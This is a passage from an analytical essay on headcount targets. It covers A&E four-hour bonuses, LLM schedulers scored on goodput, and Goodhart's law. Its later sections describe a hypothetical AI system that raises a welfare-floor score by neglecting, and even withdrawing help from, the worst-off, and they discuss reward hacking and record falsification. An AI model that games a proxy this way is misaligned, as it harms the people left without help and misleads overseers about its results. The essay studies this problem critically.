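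National waiting figures do not show whether staff followed the plan or how doctors and nurses divided their time, so there is much less evidence on effort here than in the school in Rockville. Some of the proposed measures may also have left long-waiting patients no worse off. For example, a separate children's area with its own staff can speed up children's treatment without taking a nurse away from an elderly patient. The objection applies where the two groups compete for the same staff, rooms or managers' attention.

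### Paying for a good March

NHS England has also offered hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, money for improved performance at the end of the financial year. In March 2024, the ten trusts with the best four-hour performance and the ten that improved most could each win £2 million for buildings and equipment, according to its *Urgent and emergency care capital incentive scheme*. The next ten most improved trusts could win £1 million each.

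The 2024–25 scheme was larger, at £150 million. Boothman and colleagues list prizes for the highest and the most improved four-hour performance over the year, and again for March 2025 alone. Trusts could also win money for having the fewest waits over twelve hours or reducing them most, and separately for ambulance response times. But a trust could win a four-hour prize whatever happened to its longest waits, so the new twelve-hour prizes did not remove the incentive to concentrate on easier patients.

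The conditions for March 2026 were stricter. According to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026), a trust could share in £80 million if its major department dealt with 90 percent of patients within four hours and kept fewer than 5 percent for twelve hours or more. Trusts with the most improved four-hour performance could also qualify if they had fewer twelve-hour waits. The Royal College had asked for a condition on twelve-hour waits a few months earlier. This condition resembles the value-at-risk limit on an investor, because it restricts how many patients wait over twelve hours but not how much longer they wait.

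These rules favoured some trusts from the start. Specialist hospitals treat a narrower range of patients, and several women's and children's hospitals did well. Alder Hey in Liverpool was one winner, according to the BBC's *Top performing children's hospital gets £4m bonus*. Boothman and colleagues add that some trusts could count visits to nearby minor-injury centres with those to their own major department, which raised their scores without changing how they treated serious cases.

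One trust rose from 67.1 percent within four hours in February 2025 to 88.4 percent in March, then had the steepest fall of the winning group in the following months. Three trusts that had climbed into the top ten for March dropped out in April. HSJ's *Performance dips after trusts earn bonus cash* reports that most trusts that won money for a good March then got worse. Some may have made a temporary effort to win the money. But trusts that win on a single month's results will also include some that were lucky, and their results would tend to fall back even if nobody had changed anything for the money.

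The national figures are harder to interpret. Four-hour performance rose from 73.4 to 75.0 percent between February and March 2025. Adrian Boyle, then president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, said in the College's *March* (2025) that the progress was "most likely linked to the incentives scheme". Five months later, he, Boothman and Pinedo concluded in their paper that there was too little evidence to attribute the rise to the money. They pointed out that the rise over the same month in 2024 had been twice as large, at 3.3 percentage points, and that performance often changes this much as winter ends. But there were also prizes for four-hour performance in March 2024, so that year can't show what would have happened without them.

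In 2026, performance rose from 74.1 percent in February, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, to 77.1 percent in March. It was 76.9 percent in April, according to the June edition of NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026), so most of the national gain lasted into April, after the bonus month. Waits of over twelve hours also fell, from 10.1 percent in April 2025 to 9.3 percent in April 2026. We would not expect this if hospitals had met the four-hour target by abandoning their longest-waiting patients, although those patients might have done better still if they had received more of the attention.

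### Twelve-hour waits and full wards

Over a longer period, the National Audit Office reports, the share of patients in A&E for twelve hours or more rose from about 3 percent before the pandemic to about 10 percent in 2025–26. It estimates that 1.2 million patients waited between twelve and twenty-four hours in 2025, and that more than 500,000 waited longer. The estimate for the longest waits relies on unvalidated data, and NHS England has concerns about their quality.

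By itself, this increase is weak evidence of triage, because four-hour performance also got worse for most of that time, falling from 95.7 percent in 2013–14 to 70.8 percent in 2022–23. If hospitals had mainly been shifting effort away from the patients waiting longest to protect the four-hour score, that score should have fallen less. A general shortage of capacity would make both figures worse at once.

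The recovery since 2022–23 fits triage better, because it mostly benefited people who could leave within four hours. Four-hour performance rose by about four percentage points, to 74.9 percent in 2025–26. It also improved in major departments, so the growing use of minor-injury centres cannot explain all of the gain. The share of patients waiting twelve hours or more barely moved. Boothman and colleagues note that in 2024–25 four-hour performance improved by about two points, while the share waiting twelve hours or more rose by half a point.

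But full wards could produce the same pattern without anyone favouring the four-hour score. When wards are full, an A&E department can still treat a sprained wrist faster, but it can do little to shorten the wait for someone who needs a bed. An average of 92 percent of general and acute beds were in use in 2025–26, up from 87 percent in 2011–12. Emergency patients who needed a bed were staying an average of 8.1 days, almost a day longer than before the pandemic. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave accounted for 14.7 percent of the days spent in hospital beds. They were often waiting for medicines, transport or care at home.

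The audit found that more staff did not solve this. Between March 2021 and March 2025, the number of hospital doctors rose by 34 percent and nurses by 23 percent, but waiting times did not improve comparably. NHS England's own analysis suggests that four-hour performance might return to 95 percent with 115,000 to 120,000 beds instead of about 103,000. This estimate is based on past patterns and has not been tested, but it implies that the main obstacle lies outside the A&E department.

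Full wards therefore complicate the charge of triage. In the cases philosophers discuss, someone could help the worst off but chooses not to, whereas an A&E doctor with no bed to offer has less choice. Managers and ministers have more choice, since they decide whether money and attention go to quicker treatment in A&E or to discharging patients and opening beds. The Royal College mainly objects to those decisions. It says that the bonus schemes "paper over the cracks" and that hospitals need a long-term plan to free up beds.

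### Fewer deaths under the target

The best-known study of the four-hour rule found that it saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye examined how long patients spent in English A&E departments. An unusually large number left just before four hours. The economists estimated the distribution of waits without the rule to work out which waits it had shortened and what else had changed for those patients.

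They estimated that the target reduced affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also ordered more treatment in A&E and admitted more people, some of whom might otherwise have gone home. Deaths among affected patients fell by 14 percent. To find out why, they compared patients by how ill they were and hospitals by how crowded they were, and concluded that shorter waits were a more likely cause than the extra admissions.

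Hurrying a patient who would otherwise have waited slightly over four hours can evidently matter a great deal, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that effort spent near a threshold is wasted on people who hardly need it. Some of these patients survived because they were hurried, whereas the person just below the threshold in Shields's example gains one unit out of a hundred.

The study measured the effect on people whose waits the target shortened, so it does not show that patients with much longer waits benefited too. Triage would harm those it left waiting, and there are signs that the harm could be large. The National Audit Office cites an Office for National Statistics analysis in which people who spent twelve hours or more in A&E were twice as likely to die within thirty days as those who spent two hours. It also cites a Royal College estimate of one additional death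 for every 72 patients who spend between eight and twelve hours there. Sicker patients tend to wait longer for beds, so waiting may not cause all of the difference.

The mortality study also covers a period when hospitals came close to meeting the target and few patients waited twelve hours. To reach 95 percent compliance, hospitals had to find beds within four hours for many of the patients who needed them. At 78 percent, a hospital can meet the target without finding any of those patients a bed in that time, so the lives saved under the old standard are not good evidence about the effect of the new one.

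## An AI system scored on how many people clear a floor

A teacher or a nurse can ignore a target when following it would mean neglecting someone, but software that allocates by a score makes exceptions only where its designers have written them in. The clearest working examples are the schedulers behind chatbots and coding assistants, which choose what to process first when requests arrive faster than the computers can handle them. Engineers commonly judge a scheduler by how many requests get an answer on time.

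### Goodput

A large language model reads the user's prompt and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Operators set limits, called service-level objectives, on how long users should wait, usually one for the first token and another for the pace of the rest. These limits vary with the task. In tests of a small model, *Scorpio* (Tang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) allowed half a second to start generating code and 7.5 seconds to start a summary.

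Goodput measures how much work a system completes within these limits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, describe it as the number of completed requests per second that meet their objectives. They also give a version that counts tokens:

goodput = (1/*T*) × the sum of *n* over all requests that met every deadline,

where *T* is the length of the period and *n* is the number of tokens in a request's answer. If *n* is 1 for every request, this is a headcount score divided by time. If *n* counts tokens, one answer of 1,000 tokens is worth ten answers of 100. Either way, a request that misses a deadline adds nothing, whether it is late by a tenth of a second or by ten minutes.

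Suppose a request has just missed its limit and needs five more seconds of computing. Finishing it cannot raise goodput, but the same five seconds might get several other requests done on time. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can therefore score higher by abandoning the late request, even halfway through its answer. They call this unacceptable, because getting no answer is worse for the user than getting a slow one. Their replacement score gives credit for late answers and subtracts a penalty for the wait.

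Scoring a server on goodput also disadvantages requests that are still on time but slow to process. *Cascade* (Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical server with ten long requests of six seconds each and sixty short ones of a tenth of a second each, all due within nine seconds. Processing the short requests first meets sixty deadlines in six seconds but leaves too little time for any long one, while processing the long requests first meets only one deadline.

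A plain count therefore favours short requests, just as a headcount rule favours the people who need the least help to reach the threshold. Counting tokens instead could change this. The server has time for one long request and thirty short ones, so including a long request would raise the total if its answer were more than thirty times as long as a short one's.

### What schedulers do under overload

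Scorpio, the scheduler that Tang and colleagues built, puts the requests with the least time left at the front of the queue. It also predicts when each request will get its first token and, under heavy load, rejects those predicted to miss their limits. Rejected requests still count as failures, so rejecting them improves Scorpio's score only by freeing computing time, not by reducing the number of requests counted.

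The case for rejecting requests resembles Frankfurt's case against equal shares. A server processes several requests together, and if it admits too many, they all slow down and may all miss their time limits. In tests with real conversations and heavy traffic, Scorpio's goodput was up to 14.4 times that of rival schedulers.

*Beyond Greedy Chunking* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder scheduler, SlidingServe, which keeps overdue requests but moves them down the queue to save capacity for requests that can still meet their limits. If the next batch would make some requests late, SlidingServe searches for a smaller batch, giving priority to the one that gets the most requests to their first token. Under heavy load, it missed targets up to 53 percent less often than QoServe, an earlier scheduler. Some overdue requests waited even longer as a result, which Chen and colleagues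 consider a reasonable trade-off because more requests were on time overall.

QoServe has its own form of triage, called eager relegation, which delays some requests during an overload so that the others can meet their limits. *Niyama* (2025) describes a scheduler with the same policy and reports that over 95 percent of requests met their targets when demand was 50 percent above capacity.

Adnan and colleagues looked at which requests QoServe delays. In one simulation based on real traffic, it missed few targets for short prompts and nearly all of them for long ones. Most prompts are short, so the problem was not apparent from the overall percentage. To expose it, Adnan and colleagues sort requests into six classes by length and calculate an index that equals 1 when every class has the same success rate. A scheduler that met every target except those of the longest tenth of requests, which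 make up three of the classes, would have an overall success rate of 90 percent but an index of only 0.5.

Neglecting long requests did not always produce the best count. Adnan and colleagues compared QoServe with their own scheduler, Cascade, which treats requests of different lengths more evenly. QoServe missed slightly fewer targets in two of the workloads they ran on their largest model, which they attribute to its putting long requests last. Across all the models and workloads, Cascade missed 31 percent fewer targets on average. Part of its advantage comes from avoiding waste. For example, while a request is in the queue, Cascade loads stored results from earlier in the same conversation, so loading them doesn't delay the model later.

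But Cascade also favours requests that need little computation, and does so more strongly as the queue grows. Adnan and colleagues first tried putting the requests with the least time to spare at the front. Compared with that order, a policy favouring short requests raised the success rate for prompts under 1,000 tokens from 62.8 to 83.4 percent, but lowered it for prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens from 34.2 to 16.3 percent. Cascade uses a limited version of this preference, which reduced missed targets from 41.1 to 24.3 percent in a test on a smaller model. Cascade moves requests that have already missed their limits to the back of the queue, but never drops them.

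These results come from simulations, which Adnan and colleagues checked against real hardware. The simulated times were off by an average of 1 to 5 percent for reading prompts and 9 to 19 percent for writing answers. The triage itself is not in doubt, because engineers wrote the rules for rejecting and postponing requests to get more of them done on time. The papers therefore show what people build when they pursue this score, but do not show software arriving at triage by itself.

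### How requests differ from people

Dropping a request rarely does lasting harm, because the user can send it again or the operator can pass it to another machine, as Tang and colleagues suggest for the requests that Scorpio rejects. Someone who sends hundreds of requests a week will also have some answered promptly and others late, so a scheduler that answers most requests on time may be better over the week for nearly every user, including those whose requests it sometimes drops. Luck doesn't even out like this for people far below a welfare floor. The same people may come last every time, and they may go without food or treatment.

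This defence of schedulers is weaker when the same users always send the requests that need the most computation. Adnan and colleagues mention coding agents and extended reasoning as typical sources of long prompts. If a programmer relies on such an agent, nearly all of its requests could be late, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes never notices a delay.

An immediate refusal can also be better than a long wait, because the user can then look elsewhere. Tang and colleagues present rejection as a way to prevent "starvation", the engineers' word for leaving a request waiting indefinitely. This makes sense for a request, which has no needs of its own, but a hungry person who is turned away quickly still needs food.

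### From a guarantee to a percentage

A welfare floor is usually meant to cover everyone. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) define the sufficientarian criterion as a yes-or-no test of whether every individual is above the threshold. A country with one person below the threshold fails, as does a country with a million, and the criterion gives no way to rank the two.

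*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) states sufficiency as a rule under which a public agency gives a person a resource if and only if that person would otherwise have less than the minimum. If the agency has enough for only half of the people who qualify, the rule doesn't help it choose among them, because it applies equally to all of them.

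Officials who cannot bring everyone above the threshold need some measure of how close they have come. Hertweck and colleagues call the share of individuals above the threshold an "intuitive" metric, and suggest that a sufficiently high share could count as approximately meeting the criterion. This replaces a guarantee to each person with a headcount score, which rewards a system for choosing the people who need the fewest resources to get above the threshold.

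The promise doesn't require that particular measure. Hertweck and colleagues stress that there is always more than one way to turn a criterion into a metric. Total shortfall would also work, since it is zero exactly when everyone has enough. So would the welfare level of the worst-off person, which reaches the threshold at the same moment. Any of the three can be used to check whether the promise has been kept, but until it is, the choice of measure affects who gets priority.

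Hertweck and colleagues justify ignoring how far people fall below the threshold by giving the example of a medicine that cures nobody at half the dose. This is an all-or-nothing case, like Frankfurt's food example.

They also warn that a high percentage can hide discrimination. If 95 percent of people reach the threshold, the other 5 percent might all belong to one group. They therefore propose also checking whether the same share of each group is above the threshold. A system could pass this check by helping the people in each group who need the least help to reach the threshold, so the check doesn't necessarily protect the worst-off people in each group.

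The United Nations also uses a percentage to measure progress toward a universal goal. Sahoo and colleagues note that the goal is to eradicate extreme poverty "for all people everywhere", but its indicator is the proportion of people below the poverty line.

Their cost estimates help explain the appeal of a percentage target. In the September 2026 version of their study, which covers 34 countries, reducing the poverty rate to 1 percent in each country would cost $211 billion a year. This is 19 percent of the cost of paying everyone in those countries an income equal to the poverty line, about $1.1 trillion. Ending extreme poverty completely would cost nearly that much, because governments cannot identify every poor household and would have to pay almost everyone. A government that can afford to keep 99 percent of people out of extreme poverty may therefore be far from able to afford to guarantee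 this for everyone.

### Dividing fourteen hours of help

Suppose a city lets an AI system divide 14 hours of caseworkers' time among six people. At the end of the month, the city scores the system on the share of the six who are at or above a welfare floor of 10. The system pursues only this score. It cannot alter the records or the way the city measures welfare, so it can raise its score only by choosing whom to help.

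The system first estimates how likely each person is to be at or above the floor on the scoring date, with and without help, and how many hours the help would take. In this invented example, each person gets either the full number of hours or none.

| Starting level | Chance without help | Chance with help | Hours needed | Percentage points gained per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 25 | 2 |
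| 3 | 0% | 90% | 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 5% | 65% | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 20% | 80% | 4 | 15 |
| 9 | 30% | 90% | 3 | 20 |
| 11 | 60% | 95% | 2 | 17.5 |

A larger shortfall does not always take more hours to fix. The person at 3 is entitled to a disability benefit they have never claimed, and five hours of paperwork would probably secure it. The person at 6 has debts and may be evicted, and dealing with both problems would take ten hours.

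The system then ranks people by how much each hour adds to the expected headcount. It helps the people at 9, 3, 11 and 8, in that order, which uses exactly 14 hours. The expected number of people at or above the floor rises from 1.15 to 3.6, and no other use of the 14 hours would raise it further.

The system stops helping a person once they have a good chance of being at the floor. Suppose that with two more hours, it could raise the chance for the person at 9 from 90 to 95 percent and also find them a much better flat. That is a gain of 2.5 percentage points per hour, far less than the 15 it gets from helping the person at 8. The better flat counts toward the score only through that extra chance.

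The person at 11 has a 40 percent risk of slipping below the floor. Two hours would almost remove that risk, so the system helps them before it helps the person at 8. The people at 6 and 1 get nothing, though they are much worse off than the person at 11.

Because partial progress doesn't raise the score, the system would even have a reason to withdraw help that people already receive. Suppose a caseworker visits the person at 1 for two hours a month, and only these visits keep them from falling to zero. Ending the visits would free two hours without lowering the headcount. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to a scheduler that abandons a late request halfway through answering it.

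Cascade re-evaluates its queue at every step, so a request it has postponed can move forward once the backlog clears. If nobody new arrived next month and the first four people stayed above the floor, the person at 6 would be next in line. But if people who needed only three or four hours each kept arriving, the person at 6 could wait indefinitely.

All of this behaviour follows from the score and the invented estimates. No system in the scheduler studies divided help among people, and in the school and hospital studies people made the decisions.

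### Better predictions

The system can neglect the person at 1 only if it can tell them apart from the others. If it had no information about the six people except their average cost, it would have no basis for choosing among them and might as well draw lots, which would give the person at 1 the same chance of getting help as everyone else. Better predictions remove that equal chance. Scorpio could not reject requests selectively without its forecasts, which explain at least 90 percent of the variation in response times.

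Better predictions can also help some of the worst off. A system that estimated the resources each person needs from their shortfall alone would pass over the person at 3, while one that found the unclaimed benefit would rank them second. As predictions improve, help goes more reliably to the people who need the fewest resources to clear the floor, and whether those are the worst off depends on the kind of help.

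Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured how far the two groups can differ. They studied 4,749 households eligible for a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya, where an experiment varied who received money and when. They used machine learning to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. The poorest half consumed 45 percent less per person than the half that would benefit most, but the effect on consumption was 64 percent larger in the second group. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be among the most deprived, and those headed by middle-aged people among those that gained most.

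Haushofer and colleagues also compared prediction methods. Two simpler methods greatly overestimated how much some poorer households would benefit, so the households they chose were somewhat poorer but gained considerably less. The method designed to predict differences in benefit corrected this error and so moved help away from poorer households.

That result only indirectly supports the claim that better predictions sharpen triage. Haushofer and colleagues (2025) wanted to maximize total welfare, with extra weight on gains to poorer households, so every gain counted. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, they conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". A system scored on a headcount, which the Kenyan study did not test, would need the same kind of predictions but would count a household's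 gain only if it carried the household over the floor.

Sahoo and colleagues trained policies directly on the headcount, but these reduced the poverty rate no more cheaply than policies trained on the average shortfall. The data that the headcount algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of household characteristics it uses, so they gave it a shorter list. When they gave the shortfall policy the same short list, it performed almost as well as before, so they attribute the result mainly to the headcount algorithm itself. For now, a government that cares only about the poverty rate has little reason to train a system on it, though better algorithms or much richer data could change that.

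Prediction errors can also reinforce neglect. If the system starts with a pessimistic estimate of what help would do for people like the person at 1, it never helps them and so never collects evidence that could correct the estimate. Meanwhile, its estimates for people near the floor keep improving. The Kenyan study avoided this problem because its experiment gave money to both poor and less poor households.

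Many governments already use predictive models to distribute cash, but not to maximise the number of people who clear a floor. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), cash transfer programmes reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, and many use a simple model to rank households by predicted poverty, then pay the poorest first until they reach capacity.

Sahoo and colleagues considered a payment of 20 percent of what the average poor person consumes, roughly the size of those in two well-known programmes in Mexico and Pakistan. They found it too small to lift more than a few households out of poverty. Such payments would barely improve a headcount score, however much food they bought. An AI system that took over one of these programmes and tried to lower the poverty rate would have a reason to make larger payments to fewer people, or to move the money towards households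 near the poverty line.

### Conditions that would change the result

The derivation assumes that there are not enough hours for everyone. Lifting all six people would take 49 hours, and if the city provided them, the system would have no reason to exclude anyone. AI might reduce the shortage if it could complete the benefit claim and negotiate with creditors, because caseworkers would then need fewer hours for each person. But the time saved would not necessarily help the worst off. If software halved the hours needed for everyone except the person at 1, the other five people would need 12 hours in total. Spending the two hours left over on the person at 1 would not change the headcount.

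It also matters whether the system aims to raise its score or is only graded on it. A system that had learned to copy experienced caseworkers would divide the hours as they do, even if the city later graded it on floor compliance. The score could still affect triage through selection. If the city tried ten such systems and kept the one with the highest compliance each year, it would tend to keep systems that concentrated on cases needing few hours to clear the floor. No designer would have to write a triage rule, as the designers of Scorpio did. This is an inference from how selection works, and it depends on the ten systems differing in how they treat cases that need many hours.

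Rules outside the score can also block triage. The law might entitle everyone below the floor to an assessment and a minimum number of hours. If the system had 14 hours to allocate and had to give at least two to each of the five people below the floor, it could allocate only the remaining four freely. It would still favor the people who need the fewest hours to clear the floor, but everyone below it would get some help.

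The six people in the example do not affect one another, which is unrealistic. The person at 1 might be the mother of the person at 8, who misses work to look after her. Helping the mother could then be the cheapest way to get her child over the floor. A homeless person's repeated emergencies might take up time that caseworkers would otherwise spend on others. A system that estimated these effects would spend more on the worst off, but only to the extent that doing so increased the number of other people with enough.

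### Grading a chatbot's replies to people in distress

Developers also assess chatbots by grading test replies against a written standard and calculating the percentage that pass. For users in distress, the standard might require a reply to take the danger seriously, avoid encouraging self-harm, and give a helpline number. The floor then applies to replies instead of people, but the score is still the share that clear it.

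Suppose a developer tests 1,000 replies to people in distress and finds that 930 comply, 60 fail only because they leave out the helpline, and 10 fail because they encourage self-harm. Adding the helpline would take a week. Preventing the ten dangerous replies, which occur late in long conversations, would take two months. If the next release is a month away, a team that wants the highest percentage will add the helpline, which will raise compliance from 93 to 99 percent but leave all ten dangerous replies in place. Preventing only those ten would have raised compliance to 94 percent.

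These numbers are invented, and a real team has ways to avoid the trap. It can read the failures and see that some are far worse than others. It may also be able to fix both problems eventually, because a change to the model reaches every user at once, whereas an hour of a caseworker's time can go to only one person. But the team has limited time before a release.

The choice of test conversations may matter as much as the choice of what to fix. If long conversations make up 1 percent of the test, a chatbot could fail in all of them and still score 99 percent. Yet people in serious danger might be especially likely to have long conversations. The developer could detect these failures by calculating compliance separately for short and long conversations, as Adnan and colleagues did for short and long prompts.

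## Whether this triage is a case of gaming a proxy

A chatbot team that adds the missing helpline number but doesn't fix the dangerous replies improves its score without falsifying anything. Whether the team has gamed the score depends on why the developer was measuring compliance. The same is true of an official or an AI system that spends a budget on the people nearest a threshold.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

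A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they care about. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control.

Later writers stretched the law to cover targets of every kind. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, try to restore some precision. In their usage, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy breaks down its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish four variants:

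- Regressional: a proxy usually equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also tends to pick large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: pushing a proxy to unusual values can lead to conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. An instrument that gives low readings above its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage, however accurate it is in a breeze.
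- Causal: acting on the proxy can bypass whatever linked it to the goal. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers run long, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

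AI researchers call such failures specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, but his food turned to gold too. Similarly, a student who copies someone else's homework gets the mark without learning the material.

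Gaming an objective is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a test score. *EvilGenie* (2025) defines it as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recalls an early example in which a boat sped in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing a virtual race.

Both definitions compare behaviour with what the designer wanted, which cannot be inferred from the score alone. The same allocation could therefore count as gaming for one designer but not for another who set the same headcount score.

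### A designer who cares only about the count

If the commander of a field hospital wants only to save as many soldiers as possible, a system that passes over those who would die anyway does what the commander wants. A city council that shared Dorsey's strong view of the basic minimum would likewise have no complaint about a system that left the worst-off person without help. The council's goal is the count itself, so the count is not a proxy and Goodhart's law does not apply.

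Shields and Arneson could still object to the result, but their disagreement would be with the council, because a more obedient or honest system would produce the same neglect.

Even this council needs a proxy for who has enough. Suppose its welfare records can be up to one unit too high or too low, and the system stops helping people as soon as their record shows 10. Some of them will really be at 9, and nothing will prompt the system to check. This is regressional Goodhart, because the people who appear to have crossed the threshold include those whose records are too high. But it affects people close to the threshold, so it doesn't explain why those far below get nothing.

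### A count that stands in for deprivation

Probably more often, officials want to reduce deprivation and adopt a percentage as their measure because it is easy to collect and explain. The people the system lifts over the threshold do have enough, but the score leaves out how badly off the people still below it are.

Suppose a council cares about severity and, if asked, would measure it by the sum of squared shortfalls. The council has noticed that in prosperous years more people have enough and severity falls. The table uses the five people at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9, with a threshold of 10. It compares two prosperous years, in which everyone gains equally, with a budget of 7 that the system spends first on the people nearest the threshold.

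| What happens | Resulting levels | Number with enough | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 3, 6, 8, 9 | 0 | 151 |
| Everyone gains 2 | 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 | 2 | 78 |
| Everyone gains 4 | 5, 7, 10, 12, 13 | 3 | 34 |
| Nearest-first allocation of 7 units | 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 130 |

A council that had learned from prosperous years what severity usually accompanies a count of three would expect 34. Nearest-first allocation would produce a severity of 130.

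The count and severity improve together in prosperous years because prosperity improves both. When the budget is fixed and only the recipients vary, the relationship reverses. Of all the ways to spend 7 units without waste, the one that brings the most people to the threshold reduces severity the least.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar mistake, in which a regulator assumes that a proxy and a goal are directly linked when both depend on a third factor. If that factor stays fixed, the proxy provides no information about the goal. They compare this to extremal Goodhart, because the relationship held under conditions unlike those the regulator now faces. The council's position is worse than this, since its count has become misleading as well as uninformative.

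Extremal Goodhart is therefore probably the closest of the four variants, but it fits only loosely. Its name suggests that problems start only when someone optimises the proxy very hard, whereas a headcount rule sends even the first unit of money to the person at 9. *Embedded Agency* also describes the extremal variant as hard to anticipate, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. But Sen could see in 1976, from the definition of the headcount, that the measure ignored how poor the poor were.

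The adversarial variant also fits if the council rewards an outside contractor based on the count. The contractor doesn't have to wish anyone harm, as long as the reward gives it a reason to raise the count that the council's real goal doesn't give it.

How far the allocation departs from the goal depends on what the goal is. A council that wanted to minimize total shortfall would have lost nothing in this example, but it would have reason to object in Shields's case, where a tiny gain takes priority over a huge one.

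Whether this triage counts as specification gaming is also a matter of degree. Copying homework teaches a student nothing, whereas this triage has left the people who started at 6, 8 and 9 with enough. Similarly, when a scheduler abandons a late request, other users get their answers on time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting omissions or artifacts in an objective "rather than improving the intended outcome". A headcount score has an omission to exploit, but exploiting it still does some of what the council intended. The term "gaming" seems most apt where the gains are slight and the neglect is severe.

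### Changing the record instead of the welfare

A score can also rise when nobody is better off. Someone can alter the records, leave difficult cases out of the count, or reword a survey so that people who would have rated their welfare 9 rate it 10. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. They class it as causal Goodhart if the teacher also relies on the grades, and as adversarial if the teacher answers to somebody else. An AI system or a hospital that reports to an outside body falls in the adversarial category.

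In 2009 New Zealand's government set a target, similar to England's four-hour rule, that 95 percent of emergency department patients should leave the department within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues examined recorded stays at four hospitals from 2007 to 2012, and 68 interviews with staff and managers, in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (2019).

They began with patients whose recorded stay was between 360 and 369 minutes. If staff were recording when people actually left, about a tenth of these patients should have had a stay of exactly 360 minutes, the last minute that met the target. The proportion rose above a tenth at all four hospitals once they had a six-hour target, and at one it peaked at 24 percent in 2011.

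Tenbensel and colleagues also looked for spikes among patients admitted to a ward. They took the percentage of these patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit and subtracted the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. In 2009 only one of the four hospitals had a spike, and it was small. By 2012 the spikes were around 4 percentage points at three hospitals and over 8 at the fourth.

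Neither pattern proves falsification by itself, because staff who hurried patients out just before the deadline would also produce a spike and an excess at exactly 360 minutes. In England, such hurrying appears to have saved lives. But people at all four New Zealand hospitals described "clock-stopping", recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. One interviewee called this "quite unsafe", and another objected that staff needed to know who was there.

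One hospital also enlarged the group it was counting. By 2012, 24 percent of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes, largely because the hospital sent patients referred by family doctors straight to a short-stay unit but still counted them as emergency visits. Sending them there could be good care. But because these short stays were almost certain to meet the time limit, the hospital could reach 95 percent overall by meeting it for only about 93 percent of its other patients.

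Patients benefited from real improvements in the first eighteen months of the target. Manipulation increased later, as hospitals came closer to meeting it and acquired more short-stay beds. Nobody independently checked the recorded times. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute high levels of gaming more to the strategies of senior managers than to the motives of frontline staff.

Schools can raise their pass rate by changing who takes the test. If 60 of 100 pupils would pass and the school keeps 20 of the others away, the pass rate rises from 60 to 75 percent without any pupil learning more. In 2002, the economists David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler reported that Florida schools had become more likely to classify low-income and low-scoring pupils as disabled after the state introduced high-stakes tests. The classification kept these pupils' results out of the school's rating, though some of them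 may have needed the support that came with it. No Child Left Behind limited such exclusions by requiring schools to test at least 95 percent of their pupils.

Excluding pupils does not quite manipulate the metric in the way that changing a grade does, since every recorded score may be accurate. It raises the share of pupils who pass but not the number, so a school judged by the number would gain nothing from it.

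### Would the designer endorse the allocation?

One way to tell these cases apart is to show the designer the whole allocation and ask whether they endorse it. The designer would need to see who got help, how everyone fared, what else the budget could have achieved, and how staff or software produced the records. They would need more than a report that three people out of five now have enough.

The hospital commander who cares only about survivors would endorse an allocation that saved as many soldiers as possible. The council that wants less deprivation would not endorse ending the caseworker visits that keep the person at 1 from falling to zero. It might accept giving that person no new help if nothing it could afford would make much difference to them.

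Falsified records fail the test with either designer, because even a commander who cares only about the number of survivors would not want the dead listed among them. We can therefore condemn falsification without knowing what the target was meant to achieve, whereas honest threshold triage counts as gaming only if the designer wanted something more than the count.

One difficulty is that designers may not know what they wanted. Officials inherit targets from their predecessors, and members of a council may have voted for the same percentage for different reasons. Some may never have thought about severity. When they see the person at 1 going without help, they may be forming an opinion for the first time instead of discovering one they already held.

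I think a designer's reaction, though fallible, is better evidence of their aims than the choice of a percentage, which may only reflect what data the city had.

The city can also ask the council earlier, by showing it hypothetical allocations before any system is used. Members could choose between spending 7 units to bring three people up to the threshold and spending them to raise the two worst off to 5.5 each. If the council splits evenly, there may be no fact about whether a system that follows the count is gaming it, because the council has not finished deciding what it wants. The choice then defaults to whichever allocation gets the higher literal score.

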